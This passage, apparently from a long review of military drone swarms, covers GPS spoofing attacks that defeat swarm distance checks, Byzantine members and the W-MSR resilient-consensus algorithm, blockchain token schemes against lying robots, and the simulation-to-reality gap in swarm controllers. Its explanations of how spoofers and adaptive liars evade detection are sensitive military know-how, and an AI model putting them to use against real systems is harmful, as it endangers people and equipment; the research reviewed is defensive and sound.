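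Comparing the calculated distances between receivers with their real distances works well against a single transmitter that sends the same false signals to the whole swarm. All the receivers then calculate almost the same position, so the distances between them appear close to zero. *GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two receivers are 50 m apart and each has a position error of up to 5 m. The distance calculated from genuine signals is between 40 and 60 m, while under a simple spoofing attack it is between 0 and 10 m. The attack is easy to detect because these ranges don't overlap.

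The check's threshold has to allow for normal GPS error to avoid constant false alarms. A false position only a few metres off, like those in the SwarmFuzz simulations, could therefore pass the check.

Tibaldo and colleagues designed an attack called GNSS-WASP to defeat the distance check. (GNSS, or global navigation satellite system, is the general term for GPS and its counterparts.) The attack uses several coordinated transmitters, each imitating a different satellite. Receivers in different places therefore calculate different positions, as they would with real satellites, and the group appears to shift while roughly keeping its shape. The attacker needs to know only the swarm's general location.

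In tests with real receivers about 10 m apart, the calculated distance was wrong by 0.97 m on average. In the 50 m example, such an attack might change the expected distance to 54 m, give or take 10 m, which is hard to distinguish from the genuine range. Tibaldo and colleagues add that checks against motion sensors also tend to fail, because the false position moves whenever the drone does.

The shape is only approximately right, however, so measuring over time can reveal the attack. Tibaldo and colleagues simulated a defence with four receivers at the corners of a 100 m square. The attack still went undetected over more than a square kilometre with a receiver noise of 1 m, and over about a quarter of that area with a noise of 0.3 m. Combining measurements over a second, or adding up small deviations over time, improved detection but delayed the alarm.

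If the shift were exactly the same for every drone, no comparison within the swarm could reveal it. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) simulated such a shift and found that two existing checks scored between 0.48 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection.

Park and Yoo therefore let some drones find their position without GPS, for example from landmarks seen by a camera. Their method then calculates the positions of the rest from the measured distances between drones. In a simulation, four of eight drones could find their position without GPS. The attack moved the swarm about 10 m off course without setting off any built-in alarm, but the method located the other four drones with a median error of 0.39 m.

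The method needs at least three trusted references that do not lie on one line. It still worked when a quarter of the references were false but failed when half were. The simulated cameras could track a drone only within about 4 m of the area covered by landmarks, which severely limits the method's use for a swarm over unfamiliar ground.

Motion sensors were more useful in these simulations than Tibaldo and colleagues' account suggests. A separate analysis compared each drone's motion sensors with its GPS and detected a slowly growing shift in all 20 runs at each speed tested. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack. From such an alarm, the swarm can learn that its position estimate is wrong but not where it really is.

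Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, answer GNSS-WASP by looking at the raw signals instead of the calculated positions. A real satellite is so far away that its signal crosses the swarm as an almost flat wave. The wave from a much nearer transmitter is noticeably curved. Compared with a drone at the centre of the swarm, a drone at a distance $q$ to the side receives the signal as if it had travelled an extra

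$$\frac{q^2}{2d},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the transmitter. For a satellite this is less than a millimetre, but for the simulated transmitters it was tens of centimetres at the swarm's edge. An attacker can delay the whole signal, but that delays it equally for every drone and leaves the curve unchanged.

With 16 simulated drones in straight flight, the test detected the attack in 13 to 60% of ten-second periods, depending on where the satellites were. When the swarm turned in formation with receivers that measured speed very precisely, the test detected the attack every time. GNSS-WASP's own countermeasure detected it in at most 5% of periods on the same data. But those results assume that receiver errors change randomly from second to second. When errors lasted two seconds or longer, the test detected the attack in only 0 to 12% of periods in straight flight, so the swarm may have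 to turn to check its position.

The curve is easier to detect in a wider swarm, because the extra distance grows with the square of $q$. More space between drones should also reduce the crowding that made the SwarmFuzz attacks easier. But it also weakens contact between neighbours, which makes the flock more likely to split.

These defences also give up some decentralisation. Both of Park and Yoo's methods gather data from the whole swarm for a single calculation, so they need working radio links and a drone or computer to run it. A swarm that uses them has to cope with the loss of either.

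### How realistic the attacks are

Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the swarm's control algorithm, its route and the position of an obstacle along it. The algorithm seems the easiest of these to obtain in war, because every drone in a mass-produced swarm may run the same code, and an enemy who recovers one could study it. The route is harder to obtain. Yao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infer it from simulations made before the mission, but a military force would try to keep those secret and could change the route. The paper's own simulations also left out wind and other disturbances that would make a precisely timed attack less reliable.

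Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could deceive just one drone. Yao and colleagues think so, as long as its neighbours are at least two metres away. Ranganathan and colleagues say this may be infeasible with current technology because it is difficult to aim a signal at one member of a swarm, and Tibaldo and colleagues call attacks on each victim individually "not practical". If the sceptics are right, the SwarmFuzz attack is less likely than one that shifts the whole group. A faulty receiver or a member that an enemy controls could still produce a similar false position.

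Most of the evidence comes from simulations. Yeke and colleagues used real drones, but small ones. Tibaldo and colleagues fed their false signals to real receivers by cable, since broadcasting them would have broken regulations and might have caused harm. They had trouble keeping the transmitters synchronised even on the ground, and they expect wind to add errors if drones carry the equipment. An attack in the field could therefore distort the formation more than their tests did and be easier to detect.

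The studies also concern civilian satellite signals, which anyone can imitate because their format is public and most carry no proof of origin. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to counterfeit, but a force that buys cheap commercial drones in bulk may not have such receivers. Authentication is only a partial defence, because a receiver calculates its position from when signals arrive, and an attacker can shift that position by relaying genuine signals with a delay.

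## Hostile members inside the swarm

An enemy who controls one of the swarm's own drones can make it transmit false data, and neighbouring drones will use that data as they would any other drone's. A GPS spoofer, by contrast, works from outside the swarm and has to deceive a receiver.

Suppose ten drones agree on an altitude by averaging. In each round, every honest drone moves to the mean of all ten reported altitudes, including its own. The nine honest drones start at 100 m, and the tenth reports 40 m every time, whatever it hears from the others. After one round the honest drones are at 94 m, and after $t$ rounds they are at

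$$x(t)=40+60\times 0.9^{t}.$$

After 22 rounds the nine honest drones have sunk to 46 m, because they keep compromising with a hostile drone that never compromises. With a hundred drones, the descent takes about ten times as many rounds but ends at the same altitude. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) cites the general result that, under plain averaging, a single member that holds its value constant can lead all the others to any value it chooses. The stubborn robots in Prasetyo and colleagues' swarms had lasting influence for the same reason, but the designers had put equal numbers of them on each side.

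### Byzantine members

A Byzantine member is one that sends wrong or inconsistent information, through a fault or on purpose. The definition covers both because neighbours often cannot tell them apart. *Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a robot with a dirty sensor can send the same false reports as a robot that is lying.

A broken sensor usually does less damage than a hostile member. If the tenth drone had misread its altitude once, as 40 m, and then followed the averaging rule, all ten would have agreed on 94 m, an error of 6 m instead of nearly 60. An altimeter permanently stuck at 40 m could accidentally do as much harm as a drone that lies, much as a partial failure can hold a flock in place. But a hostile member can choose the most damaging value, coordinate with others like it and behave well until a critical moment.

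An outside spoofer has less freedom than a hostile member. The spoofed drone still follows the swarm's rules, so it usually reports the same false position to every neighbour. A hostile member may signal one neighbour to climb and another to descend. LeBlanc and colleagues note that this requires a separate link to each neighbour. If drones broadcast their data or watch one another with cameras, all neighbours receive the same information.

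### Discarding the extremes

Resilient consensus is a way for honest members to agree even though a limited number of members mislead them. A widely used method is the Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced algorithm, or W-MSR, which LeBlanc and colleagues analysed in detail. The designer chooses a number $F$, the most hostile neighbours that any honest member should have to tolerate. In each round, every honest member then does the following:

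1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the $F$ highest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It averages its own value with those that remain. The average may give some members more weight than others.

Take $F=1$ and a drone with a value of 12 whose neighbours report 10, 11, 13 and 100. Plain averaging gives

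$$\frac{12+10+11+13+100}{5}=29.2.$$

Under W-MSR, the drone discards 100 and 10, so with equal weights its new value is

$$\frac{12+11+13}{3}=12.$$

The drone doesn't have to work out who is lying, and it needs to know about only its own neighbours. The drawback is that it discards the 10, which probably came from an honest drone.

A hostile neighbour could avoid the filter by reporting 12.5, but then it would barely move the average. In general, suppose a false value above the drone's own survives. The drone must have discarded $F$ values at least as high, and at most $F-1$ of them came from other hostile neighbours. So at least one honest neighbour reported a value at least as high as the false one. The same argument works for low values, so honest members never leave the range of values they started with. In *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram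 and colleagues (2022) used a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof, to verify the conditions under which W-MSR works.

A hostile member can still steer the others within that range. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 members, with the best-connected one hostile. It drove the others outside the range of their starting values under plain averaging, but not under W-MSR. Under W-MSR, it could still lead them to any value inside the range by choosing that value and never changing it. If honest drones' estimates of a vehicle's position span 400 m of road, one hostile drone might decide which part of that stretch the swarm searches.

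The filter also discards honest outliers. It cannot distinguish a hostile drone from a scout that alone has noticed a change, or from a drone relaying a new order from its commander. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) gives conditions under which a network running W-MSR can still adopt a value from outside. With $F=1$, a single drone carrying the order would not be enough to move the others beyond their current range of values.

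W-MSR suits alignment, where drones agree on a velocity, but it does not protect every flocking rule. Under the separation rule, a drone that ignores a neighbour's report of being dangerously close may collide with that neighbour if the report is true.

### What the network must provide

Staying within the honest range does not guarantee agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight members in two groups of four. Each member is linked to the other three in its group and to two in the other group. Suppose one group is at 50 m, the other is at 80 m, and $F=2$. Each member sees two values from the other group and discards both as extremes. The two groups never agree, even though no member is hostile and an enemy would have to remove five members to cut the network in two.

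The algorithm requires a network property called robustness. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of members, at least one group contains a member that hears from $r$ or more members outside its group. If each honest member has at most $F$ hostile neighbours, a $(2F+1)$-robust network is enough for the honest members to agree.

The number $2F+1$ comes from a case in which the honest members have split into a high group and a low group. A member of the high group hears from $2F+1$ members outside it, all with lower values. It discards up to $F$ of these values, and up to $F$ of the rest may be false, so at least one honest value remains to lower its own. LeBlanc and colleagues also constructed $2F$-robust networks in which agreement fails, so one link fewer is not always enough.

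Each member of such a network needs at least $2F+1$ neighbours, and the network needs at least $4F+1$ members. The second figure follows from their proof that a network of $n$ members can be at most $\lceil n/2 \rceil$-robust.

| Hostile neighbours tolerated ($F$) | Robustness required | Fewest neighbours per member | Fewest members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
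| 5 | 11 | 11 | 21 |

Meeting these minimums doesn't guarantee robustness. In the example with eight members, each member has five neighbours, but the network is only 2-robust. Algorithms whose members know the layout of the whole network can work with weaker requirements. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes the stricter requirement as the trade-off for a method that is practical to compute.

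Checking a network's robustness is hard because the definition covers every pair of separate groups. Thirty drones have about 100 trillion such pairs, and LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient way to check them for an arbitrary network. A designer can build in robustness by starting with a small robust network and having each new member listen to at least $2F+1$ existing ones. But drones keep changing neighbours in flight, so the network they started with may not last.

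### When jamming removes links

Jamming removes the spare links that resilient consensus needs. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that if each member loses up to $k$ incoming links, robustness falls by at most $k$. A 5-robust swarm tolerates two hostile neighbours per member. If each member loses two incoming links, the swarm is guaranteed only to be 3-robust, which is enough to tolerate one hostile neighbour per member. If each loses four, the swarm may tolerate none.

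The drones would also have to lower $F$ to match, but they have no quick way to find out that they should. If they keep $F=2$, a drone with four remaining neighbours, two above it and two below, discards all four values and stays where it is. If they lower $F$ too far, false values get through. An enemy with one captured drone and a jammer can therefore disrupt the swarm by cutting some of its links, without silencing it. The swarm also loses links when it spreads out to survive a microwave weapon.

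Brief losses of links are less serious. In a simulation with one hostile member, LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half the links in nine of every ten rounds, but restored the full network in the tenth. This only slowed agreement. Plain averaging needs only links that together connect everyone over a period. LeBlanc and colleagues' guarantee for changing networks also requires moments when the whole network is robust at once, and these must recur at limited intervals. A continuous jammer could prevent those moments without completely isolating anyone.

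Researchers have proposed several remedies, each with a cost:

- Relaying. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, let members receive values from beyond their immediate neighbours, which lowers the number of direct links required. But relayed values may arrive at different times, and late information can make a flock oscillate.
- Positioning. *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (2022) chooses robots' locations partly to make resilient communication more likely. A drone that moves to keep its links may be in a worse place for its task.
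- Partial agreement. In *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022), members keep some weight on their own original value. They no longer agree completely, but the error has a known limit. The method did better than W-MSR in a test where each member had only three neighbours and two members were hostile.

### Making false reports expensive

W-MSR keeps no record of past behavior, so it treats a member that has sent false values a hundred times the same as one that has always been honest. A blockchain can provide a shared record, which every robot stores and extends in blocks. Digital signatures and agreed rules make past entries very hard to alter. The blockchain can also hold a smart contract, a program that each robot runs on the same data with the same result.

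*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a swarm that used tokens to make false reports costly. Small wheeled robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the share of white ones, which was 25%. They could exchange data only within 10 cm of each other.

Sending an estimate costs a robot 40 tokens. Every robot receives a basic income of 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the payments soon become rare. Once the contract has as many estimates as there are robots, it discards those too far from the swarm's current estimate and averages the rest. Robots with accepted estimates get their 40 tokens back and share what the others forfeited. With 16 robots and three rejected estimates, the other 13 each gain about nine tokens. A robot that keeps sending false values runs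 out of tokens and can rarely report again.

The team tested 24 real robots, up to nine of which were Byzantine and always reported 0%, and ran each setting five times. Even with nine Byzantine robots, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. A plain average of 15 accurate reports and nine zeros would be about 9 points too low. The swarm took longer to settle when more robots were Byzantine. In a longer simulation, two honest robots earned much less than the rest because their first estimates were poor.

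The blockchain's computing needs were modest. On robots with a 1 GHz processor and 512 MB of memory, it raised average processor use from 5% to 31%, and memory use from 25% to about 40% after an hour. In a ten-hour simulation of 120 robots, the record grew to 74 MB, and each robot sent about 2 kB per second on average, less than 1% of its Wi-Fi capacity.

Time is a bigger constraint, because blocks are at least 15 seconds apart and a drone at 8 m/s flies 120 m in that time. The system could help a swarm decide which valley to search, but it is too slow for avoiding collisions. Strobel and colleagues kept it out of the robots' low-level control.

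The record also depends on a majority of the robots staying in contact. If more than half are hostile, its contents cannot be trusted. To prevent a minority from taking over, each robot may sign only one block in every $\lfloor N/2\rfloor+1$, where $N$ is the number of robots authorised to sign. For 24 robots that is one block in 13, so a group of 12 that loses contact with the rest soon runs out of robots that may sign. A jammer that splits the swarm in half, or a weapon that destroys half of it, could stop any new blocks from being added. Short separations did less harm, and eight robots in a large arena still reached agreement despite being out of contact most of the time.

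### Attackers who adapt

The robots that always reported 0% were easy to catch. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, simulated subtler ones, which read the rejection limit from the public smart contract and stay just inside it. They give the limit as 10 percentage points and have the liars report 9 points below the swarm's current estimate. (The 2023 paper gives 20 points, but its results fit 10 better. With nine robots out of 24 reporting zero, the first average would be about 16%, and a 20-point limit would accept the zeros.)

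If a share $b$ of the accepted reports comes from such liars and honest robots measure correctly, the estimate settles below the true value by

$$9\times\frac{b}{1-b}\ \text{points}.$$

The error is 4.5 points when a third of the reports are false and exceeds 10 points when slightly more than half are false. The contract then starts to reject the honest reports, and the estimate can fall toward zero.

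Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with votes. About every eight minutes, each robot lists the members it suspects, and the contract expels any robot that appears on at least half the lists. Robots can join the swarm during a mission, as replacement drones might in war, but they have to contribute a set number of valid estimates before they may vote.

In one simulated experiment, 12 honest robots faced a stream of hostile newcomers, with two more arriving for every robot expelled. When newcomers could vote after one valid estimate, they voted out honest robots and in some cases made up the whole swarm. When they had to provide ten valid estimates first, they still made up as much as 80% of the swarm at times, but their share fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when no more arrived. The swarm also expelled honest robots by mistake, especially when the hostile robots' lies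 were subtle, and losing honest robots could stall the blockchain.

The probation period clearly helped in these simulations, but a patient enemy could send ten good estimates before starting to lie. The subtle liars were designed to evade the old limit, not the new voting rule, so the results show little about how the rule would perform against an enemy who had studied it. The trials with real robots used eight robots and ran each of four settings once. The swarm's size changed much as it had in simulation, which is encouraging, but four runs are weak evidence.

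Pacheco and colleagues provide much stronger hardware evidence. In 200 trials totalling more than 22 hours, twelve robots had to agree on the colour of a landmark marked as valuable. Up to four were attackers, the most the method is meant to withstand. Robots stake tokens on their votes, and the contract decides only once more than two-thirds of the possible stake has been committed. A higher threshold would let a third of the robots block every decision by staying silent, while a lower one would let them supply most of the votes in a decision and win it.

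| Attack | Effect on reaching agreement |
|---|---|
| False reports about the landmarks | More time and more reports |
| Refusing to vote | A similar delay, with no extra reports |
| False reports, and no vote on the valuable landmark | The highest cost in time and reports together |
| Blocking other robots' way and view | As long a delay as the combined attack, with fewer reports |

None of the 200 trials ended in a wrong agreement. One or two attackers increased the time to agree by less than 50%, while three or four increased it sharply. In longer simulations with four attackers, the swarm failed in five of 400 runs, and the attackers ended up with more than 60% of the tokens. In the other runs, the attackers lost influence, and the average time to agree fell from 6 minutes to 3.7 minutes.

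The physical attack is the most worrying for military use. Three or four robots formed a wall in front of the landmark, and they lost tokens more slowly than robots that combined false reports with silence. Pacheco and colleagues call protection against physical interference an open problem. Their trials were also easier than combat in one respect, because the team stopped to repair robots with lasting faults.

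Pacheco and colleagues chose a blockchain over W-MSR because local averaging can leave small disagreements and may fail when a sparse network splits or attackers surround particular members. The blockchain's limit on attackers applies to the whole swarm, so it doesn't matter where they gather. But a decision needs approval from members across the swarm who hold two-thirds of the stake, so it is slow when the members are far apart. W-MSR can keep running with whichever neighbours are in range, although it may then lose its guarantee.

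### What authentication can stop

One objection is that hostile members would not be a concern, because a military swarm would encrypt its messages and have each drone sign them with a secret key. An enemy without a key could then neither read the messages nor insert false ones.

Authentication is necessary because without it, one enemy transmitter could pose as twenty drones (a Sybil attack) and overwhelm any method that assumes a limited number of hostile drones. Signatures also make it risky for a hostile drone to send conflicting messages to different neighbours, because two neighbours who compare the signed messages can prove the contradiction.

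A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but it doesn't prove that the message is true. The Byzantine robots in Strobel and colleagues' trials were registered members with valid keys, and the blockchain correctly recorded their false estimates under their names. An enemy who captures a working drone, or takes over its software, could send false data in the same way. Strobel and colleagues describe a method that hides a mission's overall goal from anyone who captures a robot, but it doesn't limit what the captured robot can report to the others.

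The swarm could cancel a captured drone's key, but someone first has to notice the capture, and the cancellation has to reach every member despite jamming. It is unclear how often an enemy could exploit a captured drone in time. On a half-hour mission, the enemy may not have time to recover the drone, extract its key and get back within radio range. Hardware that erases its keys when opened would make this harder, while reusing keys across missions would make it easier.

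An enemy who takes over the swarm's software could do more harm than one who captures a drone. W-MSR and the blockchain methods tolerate hostile members on the assumption that their number is limited, which is reasonable if the enemy has to capture drones one at a time. But if all the drones run the same program, a single flaw could give the enemy control of all of them and their valid keys.

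## From simulation to field trials and war

Most of the swarms described so far existed only in simulation. Simulation lets designers test thousands of controllers, the programs that turn a robot's sensor readings into commands, without breaking any hardware. One round of the Budapest team's simulated tuning would have taken more than three months of continuous flying with real drones. But no simulator copies the world exactly, and the difference between how a controller performs in simulation and how it performs on real robots is called the reality gap.

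*On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) describes rank inversion, in which controller A does better than controller B in simulation but worse on the robots. This is a worse problem than every controller losing the same share of its performance, which designers could allow for. With rank inversion, a designer who trusts the simulation sends the worse controller into the field.

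### Where the gap comes from

A single robot also has a reality gap, but in a swarm the errors can spread from robot to robot. Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026), in *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, explain that group behaviour arises from repeated interactions. A small error in sensing or timing can therefore change what the group does, even if every robot runs its program correctly.

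Simulators often simplify the following:

- Sensing. A simulated robot may detect every neighbour inside a neat cone. Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulate Less, Expect More*, measured the infrared sensor on Flockbots, wheeled robots 15 cm across. It worked reliably only within an irregular polygon, and 5 to 8% of its readings reported a robot when none was near.
- Communication. Messages always arrived in Schuety and Will's wargame, whereas the real drones in Budapest missed many of theirs.
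- Contact. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, saw simulated robots slip past one another and along walls, where real robots got stuck.
- Motion. Vega and colleagues told three Flockbots to drive at 25 mm per second. They averaged 22.3, 22.2 and 21.5 mm per second, so the fastest would pull away from the slowest by about 5 cm a minute. In a simulator with identical robots, that gap would never open.

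### Controllers that do better in simulation and worse on robots

Mauro Birattari's group at the Université libre de Bruxelles has studied the reality gap for years, mostly with e-pucks, the small robots that Bjerknes and Winfield used in their beacon experiments. Much of its work compares two automatic design methods, both of which test many controllers in simulation and keep the ones that score best.

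EvoStick evolves a neural network that converts sensor readings directly into wheel speeds. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2012) introduced AutoMoDe, which assembles a controller from ready-made parts. These parts are simple behaviours, such as stopping or moving at random, and conditions for switching between them, such as reaching a black patch of floor. AutoMoDe can produce far fewer different controllers than a neural network can, a limit its inventors imposed on purpose.

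*Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software* (Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues, 2016) summarizes Francesca's experiments, in which the limit lowered performance in simulation but raised it on real robots.

The two methods also searched for a good controller differently, which might have explained the result. To check this, Francesca and colleagues combined EvoStick's neural network with AutoMoDe's search procedure. The combination never outperformed EvoStick, in simulation or on robots. AutoMoDe's advantage therefore did not come from a better search procedure, so its limited controller is the likely reason.

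Hasselmann and colleagues then tested whether more advanced ways of evolving neural networks would close the gap. They ran EvoStick and several variants of three more advanced methods on five missions, including foraging and finding shelter, with 20 e-pucks in an arena of about 5 m². Each method designed ten controllers per mission. The team compared the results with those of Chocolate, which is a version of AutoMoDe, and of a program that made the robots wander at random.

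In simulation, the evolved networks did about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better, and clearly beat random wandering. On real robots, they did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than random wandering. The differences seen in simulation between the evolutionary methods also vanished. All the methods had used the standard precautions of adding noise to the simulation and varying the robots' starting positions.

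Random wandering worked about equally well in simulation and on the robots, so the simulator was not grossly wrong. This is only a partial check, because a robot that wanders at random makes little use of its neighbours and so reveals little about errors in how the simulator models interactions between robots. But Chocolate used the same simulator, and its controllers still worked on the robots.

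The recordings suggest two causes. Real robots clustered more than simulated ones, mostly against the walls, probably because the simulator underestimated friction. Some real robots also followed squashed, irregular paths instead of the orderly circles seen in simulation. Hasselmann and colleagues attribute this to slight differences in sensors and motors from robot to robot. Both problems grew worse where robots crowded together, which is where they interact most.

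### Why finer tuning can lose more

The Brussels group compares the reality gap to overfitting. A controller can learn to exploit errors in the simulator, just as some pursuing drones learned the habits of familiar opponents.

Suppose a controller's simulated score is its real quality plus a bonus from exploiting the simulator's mistakes. Controller A has a real quality of 60 and a bonus of 5, so it scores 65. Controller B has a real quality of 45 and a bonus of 30 from letting robots slide along walls that would stop them in reality, so it scores 75. A short search may find only A, but a longer one is more likely to find B, which it would then rank first. A flexible neural network also has more ways to exploit the sliding than a controller built from a few fixed parts.

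Birattari and colleagues tested whether longer optimisation really does harm. They gave 20 e-pucks four minutes to gather on one of two black areas, and scored the swarm by

$$F=\frac{\max(N_a,N_b)}{N},$$

where $N_a$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of robots on each area at the end and $N$ is the total. If twelve robots end up on one area and five on the other, the score is 0.6.

They ran EvoStick 30 times. In each iteration, it tested 100 neural networks ten times each in simulation. The team saved the best network after 4, 16, 64 and 256 iterations, then tried each saved network once in simulation and once on the robots. Between iterations 64 and 256, which added 192,000 simulated tests to each run, the average score rose in simulation but fell on the robots. Both changes were statistically significant.

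Birattari and colleagues call this overdesign and suggest stopping the search early. It is hard to know when to stop, because the simulated score keeps rising after the real one has started to fall. They call their results preliminary because they studied only one design method and one task. Schuety and Will tested their evolved rules only in simulation, so nobody knows whether their search continued past the point where real performance would have peaked.

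Evolved controllers sometimes work on real robots. Birattari and colleagues cite an experiment by Duarte's team with ten robots on open water near Lisbon, in an area of 330 by 190 m. The team evolved separate controllers for homing, dispersing, clustering and monitoring an area, then combined them in sequence for a longer mission. The controllers crossed the reality gap "nicely". Splitting the mission into simpler tasks may have given evolution fewer ways to exploit the simulator, but the experiment did not isolate that effect.

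### Testing in a different simulator

Running a controller in a second simulator might reveal, before any test on real robots, that it has overfitted to the first. Ligot and Birattari tested this idea with 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies covering 45 missions. The original teams had designed all the controllers in the same simulator and measured their performance on physical e-puck robots.

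Ligot and Birattari compared each controller's real score with the scores predicted by the original simulator, by one alternative version with different settings, and by a version with settings drawn at random from a range. They also checked how often each simulator correctly predicted which controller in a pair would do better in reality, using 43,520 pairs.

| Simulator used for the prediction | Typical error, as a share of the real score | Better controller of two picked | Average performance lost through wrong picks |
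|---|---|---|---|
| The one used for design | 100% | 47% | 26% |
| One alternative version | 51% | 54% | 22% |
| A random version | 64% | 51% | 24% |

The simulator used for design did slightly worse than chance at picking the better controller. The alternative version roughly halved the typical error but did only slightly better than chance at picking the better controller. A second simulator is therefore more useful for spotting an inflated score than for choosing between two controllers.

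The error also depended heavily on how the controller was made. The design simulator typically predicted about six times the real score for evolved neural networks, but was typically off by only about 30% for controllers assembled from ready-made parts or written by people. An army that buys swarm software based on simulated results should therefore ask how the supplier produced the controller, as well as how well it scored.

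These percentages come from tasks performed by one kind of small wheeled robot in a university laboratory, so they can't be used to predict how much performance a military drone would lose. A drone with a well-tested simulator might lose less, but wind, terrain and an enemy would add differences from the simulation that don't arise in the laboratory.

### A simulator that is worse than reality

Vega and colleagues make no attempt to copy reality closely. They measure the real robots and then make the simulated ones less capable, with less reliable sensors, more variable speeds and harsher surroundings. If a behaviour emerges even under these conditions, they expect it to emerge on the real robots too. For a set of conditions $E$, they hope that

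$$B_r(E)\ge B_s(E),$$

where $B_r$ and $B_s$ are the chances that the behaviour emerges in reality and in simulation.

The team tried this with milling, in which robots circle a common centre. Each robot turned one way if it detected another robot ahead and the other way if it did not. In simulation, the team mapped which combinations of speed and turning rate produced stable milling, dispersal or collisions. They then programmed nine Flockbots with settings from the middle of the stable region, 0.15 m/s and 0.75 radians per second. The robots milled successfully on the first full run.

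The simulation correctly predicted the outcomes of five of nine real experiments at different settings. In the other four, the robots milled when the simulation had predicted they would not. This kind of error is safer than predicting milling that does not occur.

The method also helped Vega and colleagues identify unsuitable robots without spending months adjusting the robots' programs. They first tried small airships, but air disturbances were so strong that no useful behaviour appeared in the harsher simulation. A second type of robot had sensors that were too poor. The team concluded that both needed better hardware.

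The assumption that whatever handicaps a robot also handicaps the swarm does not always hold. In the Budapest simulations, random noise reduced the oscillations of hovering drones, so a flock could pass tests in a simulator with too much noise and then oscillate when its real sensors are less noisy. The Kilobots switched decisions more reliably when their communication range was shorter. Vega and colleagues themselves note that differences between individuals can stabilise a group, as they do in bumblebee nests, where bees begin to cool or heat the nest at different temperatures.

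The simulator also has to include whatever might go wrong. Vega and colleagues could measure a sensor's false readings in a laboratory and then exaggerate them. A designer can do the same with the effects of a known jammer, but cannot measure a weapon the enemy has not yet used.

### The same program on different robots

Armed forces replace drones often, so a swarm's software may end up on machines it wasn't designed for. In *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms*, Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues (2023) tested transferring software between two robots, the e-puck and the Mercator, which is about three times as large. The two have equivalent sensors, and the researchers scaled the arena to each robot's size.

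In simulation, EvoStick's controllers did better than Chocolate's on the robot they were designed for. When the controllers were moved to the other robot, still in simulation, Chocolate's did better. Kegeleirs and colleagues blame overfitting to the simulated model of the original robot. On real robots, both methods' controllers lost performance after the move, and Chocolate's again transferred better. Rerunning the design method for the new robot gave the best results. Each swarm had only three robots, so the experiment provides little evidence about crowding or long chains of interaction.

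Imran and colleagues ran identical behaviour programs on three swarms they had built for stage performances: tabletop robots, small flying robots and roughly person-sized ground robots. In one behaviour, Fireworks, the robots repeatedly spread out and draw together. The behaviour was recognisable in all three swarms, but one cycle took 7.6 seconds on the ground robots, 12.0 on the tabletop robots and 26.9 on the flying robots.

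For the ground and flying robots, the cause was simple. The program counted control steps instead of seconds, and a cycle took about 158 steps on both. The ground robots ran 21 steps per second and the flying robots 5.9, which gives

$$\frac{158}{21}\approx 7.5\ \text{s}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{158}{5.9}\approx 26.8\ \text{s}.$$

A military swarm could have a similar hidden fault. Suppose each drone treats a neighbour as lost after 20 steps without a message. A drone running at 21 steps per second waits about one second. A drone running the same code at 5.9 steps per second waits 3.4 seconds, and a neighbour flying at 8 m/s covers 27 m in that time.

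Whether the transfer succeeded also depends on the measure used. When the robots were supposed to keep a set distance from each other, the tabletop robots stood almost still, the large ground robots drifted slowly and the flying robots never settled. A test of average spacing alone could have missed this difference.

Imran and colleagues add a second gap, the perceptual gap, between what a swarm does and what an observer thinks it is doing. They surveyed 54 audience members after three performances. Spectators found the tabletop robots' movements easier to interpret than those of the other two swarms and rated them less hostile, although the swarms shared much of their code. The robots also differed in size, appearance, sound and staging, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of movement. Trained operators with a display might also read a swarm more accurately than theatre audiences did.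 Still, the survey shows that observers can misread a swarm that is running its program correctly.

### Mixing real and simulated parts

Mixed-reality testing puts real robots into partly simulated surroundings, or connects them with simulated robots. The Budapest flights with virtual obstacles and the Kilobot trials with virtual sites both worked this way. The robots' delays, motion and breakdowns were real, but the experimenters could change the obstacles or sites without building anything.

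Combining real and simulated parts in a test is a good way to find faults in the real ones. If drones with real radios fly around a simulated mast, the test covers radio losses but not whether a camera would detect the mast in fog. Simulated drones can cheaply enlarge a small swarm, but they do not get in the real drones' way or compete with them for radio time unless someone programs them to.

Weapons engineers use a related method, hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which the actual on-board computer runs its flight software during a simulated flight. This can catch errors that a simulation of the algorithm alone would miss, as the first flight test of the US Air Force's Golden Horde programme illustrates.

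### Golden Horde

Golden Horde set out to make bombs that communicate and divide targets among themselves in flight. Engineers fitted the existing Small Diameter Bomb with a radio, a processor and a seeker that can home in on a GPS jammer. The weapons coordinated through plays, which are collective behaviours defined in advance. A swarm may select a play only under set conditions.

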